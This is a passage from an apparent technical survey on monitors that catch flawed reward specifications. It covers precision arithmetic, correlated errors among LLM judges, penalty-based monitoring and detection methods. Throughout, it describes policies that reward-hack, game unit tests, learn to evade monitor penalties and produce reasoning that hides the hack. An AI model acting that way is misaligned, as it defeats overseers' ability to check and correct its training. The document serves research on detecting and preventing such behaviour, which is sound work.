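Half the responses in AutoMonitor-Bench are bad. Flawed goals are usually rarer in practice, so a smaller share of a watchdog's warnings would be correct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 of 1,000 training tasks are flawed, and that a watchdog has 80 percent recall and a 10 percent false-alarm rate. It would flag 56 flawed tasks and 93 sound ones, so about 38 percent of its warnings would be correct.

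| | Tasks | Warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 70 | 56 |
| Sound | 930 | 93 |
| Total | 1,000 | 149 |

Only 56 of the 149 warnings, or 38 percent, are right. In general, if a share $\pi$ of tasks is flawed, recall is $r$ and the false-alarm rate is $f$, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

With the same error rates, 89 percent of warnings would be right if half the tasks were flawed, and about 7 percent if one in a hundred were. For half its warnings to be right on the original 1,000 tasks, the watchdog could raise at most 56 false alarms, a false-alarm rate of 6 percent. GPT-4o-mini's yes-or-no results on specification gaming would give 57 true warnings and 465 false ones, so about one in nine would be right.

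A watchdog with low precision can still be useful. In the invented example, someone who checks the 149 warnings finds 56 of the 70 flaws and can skip the other 851 tasks. The 93 false alarms take little effort to rule out if checking a warning means running an exploit against a grader. But they could do more harm than the flaws if an expert has to read a million-character record for each one, or if developers rewrite a reward function after every warning.

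### How many flaws a search missed

Recall is harder to measure than precision because an evaluator can check every warning but can't count the flaws that nobody found. Repeating the search at least gives an upper limit on recall. One of Rajan's attack runs found 28 hackable tasks, and three runs together found 35. If all 35 are truly hackable, the one run's recall was at most 28/35, or 80 percent, and it was lower if all three runs missed other hackable tasks.

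The pattern of repeats gives a rough idea of how many more there might be. The three runs found 28, 29 and 28 tasks, and 29 of the 35 turned up in at least two runs. It follows that 21 tasks appeared in all three runs, 8 in exactly two and 6 in only one. Ecologists who want to estimate how many species a survey has missed use a formula by Anne Chao,

$$\hat{N} = S + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

where $S$ is the number of species seen, $f_1$ the number seen in one sample only, and $f_2$ the number seen in exactly two. Here it gives 35 + 36/16, or about 37 hackable tasks, which would put the first run's recall near 75 percent.

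Even that estimate is likely to be optimistic, because all three runs used the same attacker and the same prompt. Repeating the runs can reveal flaws that the attacker finds only sometimes, but not those it never finds. Using two different watchdogs has the same limitation if their blind spots are similar.

The more two watchdogs resemble each other, the more their agreement overstates how much they cover. Suppose that a set of graders has 100 flaws and that both watchdogs can detect only the same 60 (all figures are invented). Each independently finds 80 percent of those 60, which is 48 flaws, and about 38 of these are found by both. An evaluator who assumes that the watchdogs' errors are unrelated will see that the second found about 80 percent of what the first found and conclude that its recall is about 80 percent, when it is actually 48 percent.

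A search by a different method can expose flaws that the first method misses. When Rajan used a language model to make one-shot attacks, it found none of the flaws in the five science graders that accepted his corrupted outputs. One of these graders checked only the number of rows and the lowest value in each table, so it gave full marks when he replaced the locations of those values with "not a number". More runs of the same attacks might have made the graders look safer without improving the estimate.

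### From planted flaws to natural ones

Evaluators plant flaws partly because natural ones are scarce. Li and colleagues found that research agents rarely hacked when their instructions forbade it, and that the hacks observed were of only a few types. HackBench therefore combines 41 records of natural hacks with 128 in which a model inserted hacking commands into an honest record and changed the later output to match.

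A watchdog's recall on planted flaws predicts its recall on natural ones only if both are about equally easy to notice. There is good reason to doubt this for watchdogs trained on planted examples. After Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on insecure code, its miss rate fell from 59 percent to zero on further insecure code but rose from 49 to 86 percent on specification gaming in code. The model still missed 70 percent of the specification gaming after training on their full set of 153,581 examples.

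Quan and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained Qwen3.5-4B as a detector. On new records from the datasets it had trained on, its AUROC was 0.997. When they held out each dataset in turn and tested on it, the AUROC averaged 0.895, compared with 0.859 before training. On School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of paired hacking and clean responses, training made the detector worse. Randomly splitting one dataset into training and test records overstates a detector's skill, because the detector can learn quirks of how the dataset was made, such as recurring templates.

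*Do Synthetic Trajectories Reflect Real Reward Hacking?* compared synthetic reward hacks in code generation with hacks that emerged during reinforcement learning. Monitors trained on the synthetic hacks did not generalize well to the emergent ones, according to the machine-written summary in PulseAugur's *Study finds synthetic reward hacking data doesn't reflect real-world AI behavior*. The researchers used conflicting unit tests to provoke the emergent hacks, so these were not entirely natural either.

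Watchdogs without special training do not always detect planted flaws more easily than natural ones. The untrained Qwen3.5-4B had an AUROC of 0.716 on TRACE, which is synthetic, and 0.881 on MALT, which includes unprompted behaviour. The two datasets differ in other ways too, but the comparison shows that marking down every result on planted flaws is not a reliable correction.

An unrealistic test setting may also matter less than unrealistic flaws. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an auditing agent real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. Reward-hacking audits rose from 4.6 to 32.8 percent on their measure of how hard audits are to tell from real use, but the rate of hacking did not change significantly. This is reassuring about staged scenarios, though the audits were still far from indistinguishable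 from real use.

The most direct check is to collect natural flaws without using the watchdog, then compare its recall on them with its recall on planted ones. Small samples make this comparison imprecise. If a monitor caught 25 of 41 natural hacks (an invented result), its true recall could lie anywhere from about 46 to 74 percent. The selection of natural cases can also be biased. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, which they later tested as a monitor, to find candidates for people to audit, so a natural hack that it overlooked could not enter the benchmark.

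### What a performance report should state

To interpret a recall figure, the reader needs to know which flaws the evaluator counted, how the evaluator knew about them, and whether they were natural or planted. The false-alarm rate should come with a description of the clean cases, which should include honest failures as well as successes. Without honest failures, a monitor that has only learned to flag bad work will appear to detect cheating. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) reports that a more capable monitor is better at distinguishing cheating from honest failure.

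The report should also give the exact model, prompt, threshold and form of input. Quan and colleagues found that removing the policy's written reasoning from the records raised one detector's AUROC from 0.779 to 0.849 and lowered another's from 0.977 to 0.950. The report should include results for each source and type of flaw beside the total, along with the number of repeated runs, the cost and any cases the evaluator excluded.

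A useful statement might read, with invented figures: "Running exploits against the reference solutions showed that 40 of 200 tasks were hackable. In one run the watchdog flagged 30 of the 40 and 12 of the other 160." These counts give a recall of 75 percent, a false-alarm rate of 7.5 percent and a precision of 71 percent. If a developer expects only 7 percent of its own tasks to be flawed, the formula above gives a precision of 43 percent on those tasks, provided that recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same.

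## Shared errors and gaming of the watchdog

A watchdog that finds 75 percent of the flaws in a test set may add little protection if the grader also misses the other 25 percent. The fifth premise, that a watchdog's errors differ from those of the system it inspects, can fail in three ways. The watchdog and the system may share a blind spot because their training was similar. A developer may make the watchdog's verdict part of the reward, so that training pushes the policy towards whatever the watchdog wrongly accepts. Or the policy may be more capable than the watchdog, which then cannot judge what the policy is doing. A developer cannot deal with these problems separately, because the most capable watchdogs also tend to share the most errors with the systems they inspect.

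### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance. The more accurate two models were, the more often their mistakes coincided, even when the models came from different companies.

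This overlap distorts a judge's marks, because a judge that would have made the same mistake tends to accept it. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine models marked other models' written answers without seeing the correct solutions. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for each model's true accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, passed 71 percent of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, 51 percent against 41.

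More recent models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers in 400 pairs with trusted labels. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Among five weaker open-weight models (which anyone can download), the correlation was 0.20.

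A standard formula converts such a correlation into an effective number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

where $n$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\rho}$ is their average error correlation. The three frontier models count as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, got 2.2 for nine models from seven developers, which had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Their majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of 1,000 questions, while the best single model managed 71.8 percent. Judges with the same error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94 percent. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong on about one question in eleven.

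Shared errors also appear in skills that a watchdog needs. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini answered 568 forecasting questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but a vote among the 15 scored 84.3 percent, lower than the best single model's 90.5 percent.

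Question difficulty seems to explain little of why models fail together. Kohli estimated that it accounts for 7 to 14 percent of the shortfall in the main test, and when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, the correlation among frontier models hardly changed. Faulty labels are a more serious concern. If a benchmark's label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly is marked wrong, so good judges appear to err together. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors barely changed the correlation in their main panel of weaker models. However, a few mislabelled pairs in a hundred could account for much of the 8 percent that the frontier models got wrong, so 0.56 may be too high.

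### What a second watchdog adds

Suppose that one watchdog misses a share $m_1$ of flaws, another misses a share $m_2$, and their misses have correlation $\rho$. The share that both miss is

$$m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

The table applies this formula to 1,000 flaws and a frontier model that misses 8 percent of them. The error rates and correlations are those Hossain and colleagues measured for picking the better answer, and may not hold for finding flaws in goals.

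| Second watchdog | Share it misses | Correlation with the first | Flaws that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 80 |
| Frontier model, if its errors were independent | 8% | 0 | 6 |
| Frontier model from another developer | 8% | 0.56 | 48 |
| Open-weight model | 34% | 0.07 | 36 |

If the two frontier models' errors were independent, the second would catch 74 of the 80 flaws that the first missed. With the measured correlation between their errors, it catches 32. The open-weight model is far less accurate but catches 44, because it fails on different cases. If it misjudged sound cases as often as flawed ones, it would also raise false alarms on about 340 of every 1,000, so pairing it with the first model makes sense only where developers can check warnings quickly.

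The calculation also applies when the first model is the grader. Training can then reinforce the 80 flaws that the grader misses, and a frontier watchdog would miss 48 of them. That is 60 percent, compared with the 8 percent of all flaws that this watchdog misses.

### Leniency towards familiar text

A watchdog may also be more lenient toward text that resembles its own. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, collected 9,312 verdicts from four families of open-weight models. To separate favoritism from answer quality, they compared how different judges rated the same answers. Each family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from that family's judge than from the other three. Controlling for human quality ratings did not shrink the effect. Familiarity may explain much of it, since judges found their own family's text easier to predict, and controlling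 for this cut the estimated effect by 61 percent.

Researchers dispute how much of a model's apparent preference for its own answers is bias. A judge may prefer its own answer because that answer is better, or because the question is hard and the judge is guessing. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how readily a judge favours its own wrong answer with how readily it favours a wrong answer from a model of similar ability. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) cites work by Roytburg and colleagues that attributes roughly 90 percent of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty. Shared mistakes are better established than self-preference bias and can occur without it.

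Hiding which model wrote an answer does little to remove a judge's preference for its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a test on medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and revealing the names changed the effect by only about 8 percent. Where the material appears in the conversation can matter more. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), monitors more often failed to report a risky action when it appeared as their own earlier turn than when a user presented the same action in a new conversation. Telling a monitor that the same model had produced the action did not by itself have this effect. A developer can avoid the problem by starting each inspection in a new conversation. Tests on prepared examples may also overstate the reliability of an agent that checks its own work.

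### When the verdict becomes part of the reward

A watchdog that reports to its designers leaves the specified goal alone until they change it. Many developers would like to go further and subtract points whenever the watchdog raises a warning. The policy then trains on

$$R(x,y) = \tilde{r}(x,y) - \lambda\, w(x,y)$$

where $\tilde{r}$ is the original reward, $w$ is 1 when the watchdog flags the response and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the penalty. The watchdog is now part of the grader. A response that earns a high reward and escapes a warning scores best, whether it is honest or belongs to the cases that the watchdog gets wrong. Those cases are exploits of the new reward, and training can find them just as it found the exploits of the old one.

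*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* tested this on the programming task where a policy can replace the function that checks its code. In most runs, penalties from a language-model judge failed to prevent hacking, because the policy learned to cheat in ways the judge tended to miss. The judge, Qwen3 235B, was far larger than the 4-billion-parameter policy.

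The researchers also simulated monitors by taking the true labels and reversing some at random, so that the monitor was right 90 or 70 percent of the time. These did as well as or better than real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. Random errors have no pattern for a policy to learn, so cheating remained less rewarding than an honest attempt (an average of 0.8 points against about 1.25 under the 90 percent monitor). A policy that learns the pattern in a real monitor's errors is far more likely to get away with cheating. Accuracy measured before training therefore poorly predicted how well a monitor would work as a penalty. Frequent or heavy penalties suppressed more hacking, but they also led policies to learn evasion more often.

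### Training an auditor against a hacker

One response is to expose the watchdog to this pressure in advance. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this in two stages for a reward model trained on human preferences.

In the first, a language model called the *Hacker* learns to get high scores from the reward model while escaping detection by the *Auditor*, a small classifier that takes the reward model's internal activity as input. The Auditor learns to distinguish answers that people preferred from suspicious Hacker answers. A Hacker answer counts as suspicious if it scores higher than the preferred answer and, in the reward model's internal activity, lies in a different direction from the rejected answer than the preferred answer does.

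In the second stage, the researchers freeze the Auditor and train an ordinary policy on

$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \times A^{\gamma}$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score, $A$ is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine, and $\gamma$ sets the severity. On average the Auditor gave genuine answers 0.89 and exploits 0.21. With $\gamma = 2$, an answer rated 0.89 keeps 79 percent of its reward and one rated 0.21 keeps 4 percent.

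The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, one of the three models tested. The third column of figures is a useful comparison because it shows the results of retraining the reward model using the Hacker's answers but not the Auditor.

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary reward | Retrained reward model | Reward gated by the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
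| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Answer length, in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Coding answers that game the tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Coding problems solved | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

The Auditor removed most of the exploitation with little or no loss of useful performance, and it did better than retraining on the same examples. But nearly a fifth of the coding answers still gamed the tests. An Auditor trained on flattery also detected padded answers well, and vice versa. Transfer to or from code was poor, with scores between 0.55 and 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The Auditor might therefore miss an exploit unlike any in the Hacker's repertoire.

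Beigi and colleagues justify freezing the Auditor by arguing that ordinary training puts less pressure on it than a Hacker trying to evade it. The results support this for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three well-known exploits, but do not cover a policy stronger than the Hacker or a much longer training run. The Auditor also depends on the reward model, because it takes that model's internal activity as input and learns what counts as genuine from the same human preferences. The researchers acknowledge that it may miss faults in the preference data. If labellers consistently preferred confident wrong answers, both the reward model and the Auditor could treat them as good.

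### Reasoning that stops revealing the goal

Many monitors read a policy's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Earlier work had shown that penalising a model based on a monitor's verdict can make this reasoning less informative. In October 2026, Yan and Hewitt reported in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that a misspecified reward can have the same effect even when training involves no monitor.

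The two models in each pair were trained from the same starting point and on the same prompts. One got a reward that matched the stated task, and the other got a misspecified reward. The experiment used three open-weight models (gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron) and three tasks.

| Task as stated | What the misspecified reward paid for | Hack rate, correct reward | Hack rate, misspecified reward |
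|---|---|---|---|
| Answer within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 0% | 100% |
| Score two answers that people had liked equally | Favouring Gemini's answer over Claude's | 0% | 93–100% |
| Write code that passes every test | Passing some tests and failing others | 11–15% | 59–67% |

A monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, then read the task and the reasoning and judged whether the model was pursuing the stated task. It flagged only 18 percent of the hacks. In the word-limit task, models reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote answers up to three times too long. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code". Yan and Hewitt's explanation is that a model mostly reasons about its prompt, while training on the reward changes what the model does.

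A stronger monitor helped only when the reasoning still contained a clue, such as a draft of the faulty code. Removing the word limit from the prompt made monitoring harder for two of the three models and easier for the third, so the mismatch between what the models were told and what they were rewarded for did not fully explain the difficulty.

One proposed remedy uses a language model to work out which behavior the reward favors. During a first training run, the developer saves answers and their scores. A language model reads a selection of these and writes eight possible descriptions of the reward. The developer keeps the description that most raises an untrained model's score when added to the prompt. The developer then restarts training from scratch with the description in half of the prompts, but trains the model to produce the resulting reasoning without the description, so the model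 learns to state the rewarded aim in its reasoning.

After this training, the monitor detected 85 percent of cases, up from 18 percent. Two combined measures that also penalise false alarms, with 1 as a perfect score, rose from 0.13 to 0.37 and from 0.17 to 0.59. False alarms also increased, most of all for correctly trained models in the judging task. The training did little to reduce the hacking itself, which fell from 87 to 79 percent of cases.

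The descriptions may be more useful than the retrained models. One was "The reward function favors the response authored by Gemini, regardless of response quality." A developer who reads this knows what the flaw is and can repair the reward without a second run. Such a description is in effect the output of a watchdog that infers a goal from scored examples, and its accuracy is easy to test.

These rewards were harsher than most real misspecified rewards, because a program that passed every test earned nothing, whereas an ordinary loophole rewards honest work as well as cheating. Results from other models are also mixed. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) examined copies of two models saved during training on reward-hacking objectives, and measured how often a monitor detected a hidden influence on the models' choice of software library.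 Detection fell from 75 to 25 percent for OLMo but stayed between 88 and 94 percent for GPT-OSS. The paper describes these small samples as illustrative.

### A policy more capable than its watchdog

A judge that cannot solve a problem has trouble recognising a correct solution. In Kim and colleagues' data, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones, because they marked right answers wrong whenever they would have answered differently. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no statistical correction for such errors can cut the amount of trusted data needed by more than half.

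*Hacking or Just Failing?* gives a small example of a weak monitor's errors. A Gemini model caught 6 to 11 of 14 exploits, depending on the prompt, and raised at most three false alarms on 35 honest episodes. An 8-billion-parameter model reliably flagged episodes with an unfamiliar exploit, but its explanations were false, and it apparently misread an addition as a removal. Someone who counted only the warnings would have thought the model understood the exploit. The two models differ in more than capability, so the comparison cannot isolate its effect. For exploits whose mechanism was already known, a simple two-rule check outperformed both models.

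A weaker model can still be useful if it has help judging. GPT-5.6-Luna hardened coding graders against the stronger Claude Opus 5 because it could run its repairs and test them on honest solutions. A capable policy has a further advantage over the watchdog if it can recognise when it is being tested.

Using a frontier model as the watchdog narrows the capability gap but increases the overlap in errors. Hossain and colleagues found that the three most accurate judges were also the most alike.

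### Three replies and their evidence

The simplest remedy is to use a watchdog from a different developer than the policy or the grader, much as Berlin and Swanda use models from several vendors. This should remove the family preference that Awuni and colleagues measured, but the evidence that it removes shared mistakes is weak. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between frontier models from different providers and 0.40 among Gemini models. Kim and colleagues found that a shared developer raised the rate at which two models gave the same wrong answer by only 2 to 7 percentage points. Kohli found that cleverer ways of combining votes recovered at most 11 percent of the accuracy that the nine judges lost through shared errors. A large difference in capability, or a method other than reading, such as running the code, seems to provide more independence than a different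 developer does.

Developers can also use some watchdogs in training and hold others back for inspection. Training cannot directly adapt a policy to a verdict that never enters the reward. The experiments on penalties show why this separation is needed, but they do not measure how well a held-back watchdog would work. If it shares errors with the watchdog used in training, answers that get past one may well get past the other. Developers who discard every run that the held-back watchdog flags, and keep trying until one passes, also select for its errors, though far more weakly than training would. Holding a monitor back also does not protect against the effect that Yan and Hewitt describe, which arose with no monitor in training.

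The third reply is to build a watchdog with no goals of its own. Barnett warned that a system which understands values might lie about them, and this applies to any watchdog that has picked up goals. LawZero, a research organisation led by Yoshua Bengio, proposes to build a predictor that has none. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, distinguishes predicting what will happen from making predictions in order to bring something about. The predictor would estimate the probability that a statement in ordinary language is true, given the evidence. A developer might ask it how likely a given answer is to pass the tests without solving the problem.

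The proposal depends on training that only removes inconsistencies among the predictor's beliefs. Its deployed predictions would never feed back into its training, and their consequences would not influence which later predictors the developers keep. Nothing would then reward a prediction for its effects, which is why Bengio and colleagues call the predictor *disinterested*. They want to put any part of a system that needs to act in separate code that people can inspect and the predictor can block.

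Bengio and colleagues support the design with two semi-formal arguments, one for the accuracy of the predictions and one for their safety. Both arguments assume that training succeeds, so experiments are needed to show how closely a real predictor would match the ideal. Even a predictor with no stake in the outcome could share other models' mistakes if it learned from the same text. If a developer used its probabilities as a reward, training would push the policy to exploit the predictor's errors, as it would with any other grader.

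## How watchdogs compare with other ways of catching a wrong goal

Developers can also catch a wrong goal without a watchdog. People can read the goal or the policy's work, and hidden tests or more expensive graders can recheck the policy's answers. Other methods alter an answer to see what its score depends on, monitor the policy's actions and reasoning, or read the policy's internal activity. Two other approaches change the goal instead of inspecting it.

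### Human review

People can say what the designers meant, so most of the other methods rely on them at some step. They also notice some flaws that models miss. In OpenAI's review of SWE-Bench Pro, for example, engineers were more than twice as likely as AI agents to report tests that check too little.

But reading a grader does not replace attacking it. Rajan's attacker found exploits in SWE-bench Verified after engineers had screened every task, although the engineers had been looking for tests that reject valid fixes. Zeng and colleagues confirmed exploits in 47 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark.

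Time also limits how much people can read. A training run with 256 answers at each of 300 steps, like those of Lyu and colleagues, produces 76,800 answers. At one minute per answer (an invented figure), reading them all would take 1,280 hours. During training, people can therefore read only a sample or whatever another method flags.

### Hidden tests, judges and edited files

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three automatic methods on the same 154 hard programming-contest problems, which the researchers gave to coding agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each agent worked in a folder that also held the test cases and the script that ran them, so it could cheat by copying the expected answers or changing the script. To detect this, the researchers ran up to ten tests per problem that they had withheld from the agent, checked whether the agent had edited or deleted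 the test files, and had language models judge the final code. A person reviewed the flagged cases.

The three agents produced 14 confirmed hacks in total. The hidden tests flagged only code that passed the visible tests and failed a hidden one, so they caught seven hacks and missed the four that passed every test and the three that failed the visible tests. They also flagged four honest solutions that were too slow or missed an unusual case. In three other submissions, Claude used a shortcut that did not solve the problem in general but passed both sets of tests, which came from the same pool and so had the same gaps.

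The check for edited files caught one of the 14 hacks, and in that case the submitted code was correct anyway. Its other warnings came when Gemini deleted the test script after solving the problem, apparently to tidy up.

The GPT-5 judge did best. On ordinary problems, it raised one false alarm and missed no known hack in the OpenAI and Anthropic agents' submissions. Only four of those submissions contained hard-coded answers, so this is weak evidence that it would catch other hacks. Nobody read all the unflagged submissions either, and any with a hack that every method missed would have been counted as honest.

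Nine problems had tests that rejected some correct answers or contradicted the task. On these, the agents hacked in 22 to 44 percent of attempts, compared with about 2 percent or less on ordinary problems. With these nine included, GPT-5 missed 16.7 percent of hacks and flagged 1 percent of honest work. METR found the same miss rate on longer and more complex tasks, but a false-alarm rate of 4.6 percent. Both of GPT-5's misses in *EvilGenie* involved one problem with an incorrect test case. The judge did not receive the tests, so it could not detect that the code was fitted to a wrong answer.

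### Where to spend a limited number of strong checks

Developers often have a cheap grader and a more reliable one, such as a full test suite, that costs too much to run on every answer. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) studies how to use the reliable grader sparingly during training. A developer has to decide which of the cheap grader's accepted answers to check, and what reward to give a hack that the reliable grader catches.

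GRPO reinforces an accepted answer more when few other answers to the same problem pass, as in Lyu and colleagues' runs on hard problems. In a group of 16 answers, a passing answer's advantage is 3.75 if it is the only one to pass and 0.56 if twelve pass, so an uncaught hack gains nearly seven times as much in the first case. Li and colleagues therefore check whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest passes, until the budget runs out.

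The reward for a caught hack matters because the policy learns only from differences in reward within a group of answers. On the researchers' LeetCode programming task, the weak grader gives 3.5 to an answer it accepts and 0.5 to a well-formed answer it rejects. Suppose four of the 16 answers in a group are hacks and the other twelve fail. If the strong grader lowers the hacks to 0.5, all 16 answers score the same and the policy learns nothing from the group. The researchers instead give a caught hack $2b - a$, where $a$ is the reward for passing and $b$ the reward for failing. Here that is −2.5, which is as far below the reward for failing as 3.5 is above it. Training then discourages the hacks as strongly as it would otherwise have encouraged them.

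The researchers started from a small model that already hacked in about a quarter of its answers and trained it for 40 more steps. Every run with checks used the −2.5 penalty.

| Accepted answers that got a strong check | Hacks in the last ten steps |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| A third, picked singly at random | 46–56% |
| A third, in whole groups picked at random | 36–52% |
| A third, in whole groups with the fewest passes first | Near zero |

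Targeted checking worked in all three repeats. It needed about half as many strong checks as random checking because the number of accepted answers fell along with the hacking. The penalty mattered just as much. In another comparison, the researchers checked the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step. By the end, 46 percent of answers were still hacks when caught hacks received the ordinary failing reward, but almost none were when they received the penalty.

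Checking a fifth of accepted answers was enough to curb hacking, but when only a tenth were checked, hacking stayed at 40 percent in one run and 45 percent in another. On a second task, *Countdown-Code*, targeted checking used 28 percent as many strong checks as checking everything, and the policy's accuracy on new problems stayed within about two points of its accuracy with full checking.

Random spot checks failed here, which is a useful warning because they are an obvious way to save money. But these experiments used models of 3 and 4 billion parameters, and the strong grader was cheap to run. Li and colleagues also assumed that the strong grader was reliable. If it had blind spots, training would push the policy towards them.

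### Changing the form of an answer

*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) describes the Evaluator Stress Test, which changes an answer and has the grader score it again. If the score drops when bullet points become paragraphs, the grader was rewarding layout. In a game or robot simulator, the test slightly changes physical constants or adds noise to the observations. A policy that loses its high reward after such a change was probably exploiting a bug in the simulator.

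For text, the test compares two drops in score:

$$G = \frac{\Delta_{\text{form}}}{\Delta_{\text{form}} + \Delta_{\text{content}}}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{form}}$ is the average drop when only the layout changes, and $\Delta_{\text{content}}$ is the average drop when the test keeps the layout but paraphrases the text or extracts its main points. A value above 0.6 triggers a warning. In the paper's example of an honest answer, the drops are 0.08 and 0.15, so $G$ is about 0.35. In its example of gaming, they are 0.31 and −0.12, so $G$ is about 1.6. $G$ is supposed to lie between 0 and 1, so the formula as stated does not handle negative changes correctly. Paraphrasing also may not measure content, since a good answer should still be good after a faithful paraphrase.

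In reinforcement learning, the researchers combined the stress test with other detectors and compared the warnings with experts' labels on 2,156 episodes from 15 environments. The warnings had 78.4 percent precision and 81.7 percent recall. For language models, they report overall precision of 74.2 percent and recall of 78.6 percent, but those figures are identical to those for their best single combination of task and judge. In their comparison of detectors, the full set had 71.7 percent precision and 75.2 percent recall.

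The stress test can't detect an exploit that survives a change of form. It found only 12 to 18 percent of cases of confident falsehoods, flattery and invented citations. A detector that tracks whether the judge's scores still agree with human ratings found 67 to 71 percent of these cases, and the full set found 71 to 75 percent. The stress test did better than the tracker on exploits that depend on format, finding 76 percent compared with 48 percent.

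The method added 2 to 4 percent to computing costs, plus about 25 minutes of human checking for a fine-tuning run with ten saved checkpoints. Its warnings came a median of three checkpoints before human raters noticed a decline in quality.

### Reading the policy's record or its internal activity

A monitor can read what a policy writes and does, as the judge in *EvilGenie* did with finished code. If the monitor relies on the policy's written reasoning, training can remove the evidence, as it did in Yan and Hewitt's experiment. Actions are harder to leave out of the record, but the monitor still has to understand them.

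*Activation-based detection* uses the numbers a network computes internally while it writes. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on the internal states of Qwen3-8B as it solved programming problems. Combined with simple features of the finished files, the classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.997 at telling cheating from honest attempts at the same problem. The check took 8 milliseconds and required no further use of the language model. A version that uses only the internal states can raise a warning before the policy finishes writing.

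Detectors were much better at recognising attempts to cheat when their training examples included failed attempts. A policy may, for example, delete one failing test and still fail another, so its attempt earns no reward. On problems with editable tests, detectors trained only on successful cheating scored between 0.13 and 0.65 at recognising attempts, where 0.5 is guessing. Training on all attempts raised the scores to at least 0.96. A developer who wants to discourage cheating should therefore label failed attempts as well as successful ones.

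The labels came mainly from GPT-5.4, which read the finished files. A human audit of 305 cases confirmed 97 percent of the labels, but a language model assisted with that audit. The detector could learn GPT-5.4's mistakes, so it is not independent of language-model judges even though it reads internal states.

*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) labels its examples differently. Its detector learns from the activations of one model fine-tuned entirely on reward hacks and another fine-tuned on none. The researchers test it on models trained on mixtures of hacking and non-hacking examples. Training the detector this way avoids labelling each answer but makes the target less precise, because a model trained to hack can still write an honest answer.

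Experiments have given mixed results on whether such a detector can also serve as a penalty. Jiang and colleagues used theirs this way and cut the share of passing solutions that cheated from 82–91 percent to 1–5 percent. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, most policies still learned to hack under a similar penalty. They first used kinds of answers that the detector already misclassified, and later their internal activity shifted away from what it could recognise.

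The source of the training data may explain part of the difference. Jiang and colleagues trained their detector in the same coding environment, while the other project trained its main detector on task-relevant datasets from outside the environment. When that project trained a detector on output from three earlier runs of its own environment, the penalty did suppress hacking. But in runs with a new order of problems, the policy's internal activity still drifted away from the detector. A detector can therefore become less reliable even while the hacking rate stays low.

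### Changing the goal instead of inspecting it

Inverse reward design treats the reward that designers wrote as evidence of what they wanted. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that people choose a reward because it produces good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. In symbols,

$$P(\tilde{r} \mid r^*) \propto \exp\!\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[\,r^*(\xi) \mid \tilde{r}\,]\big)$$

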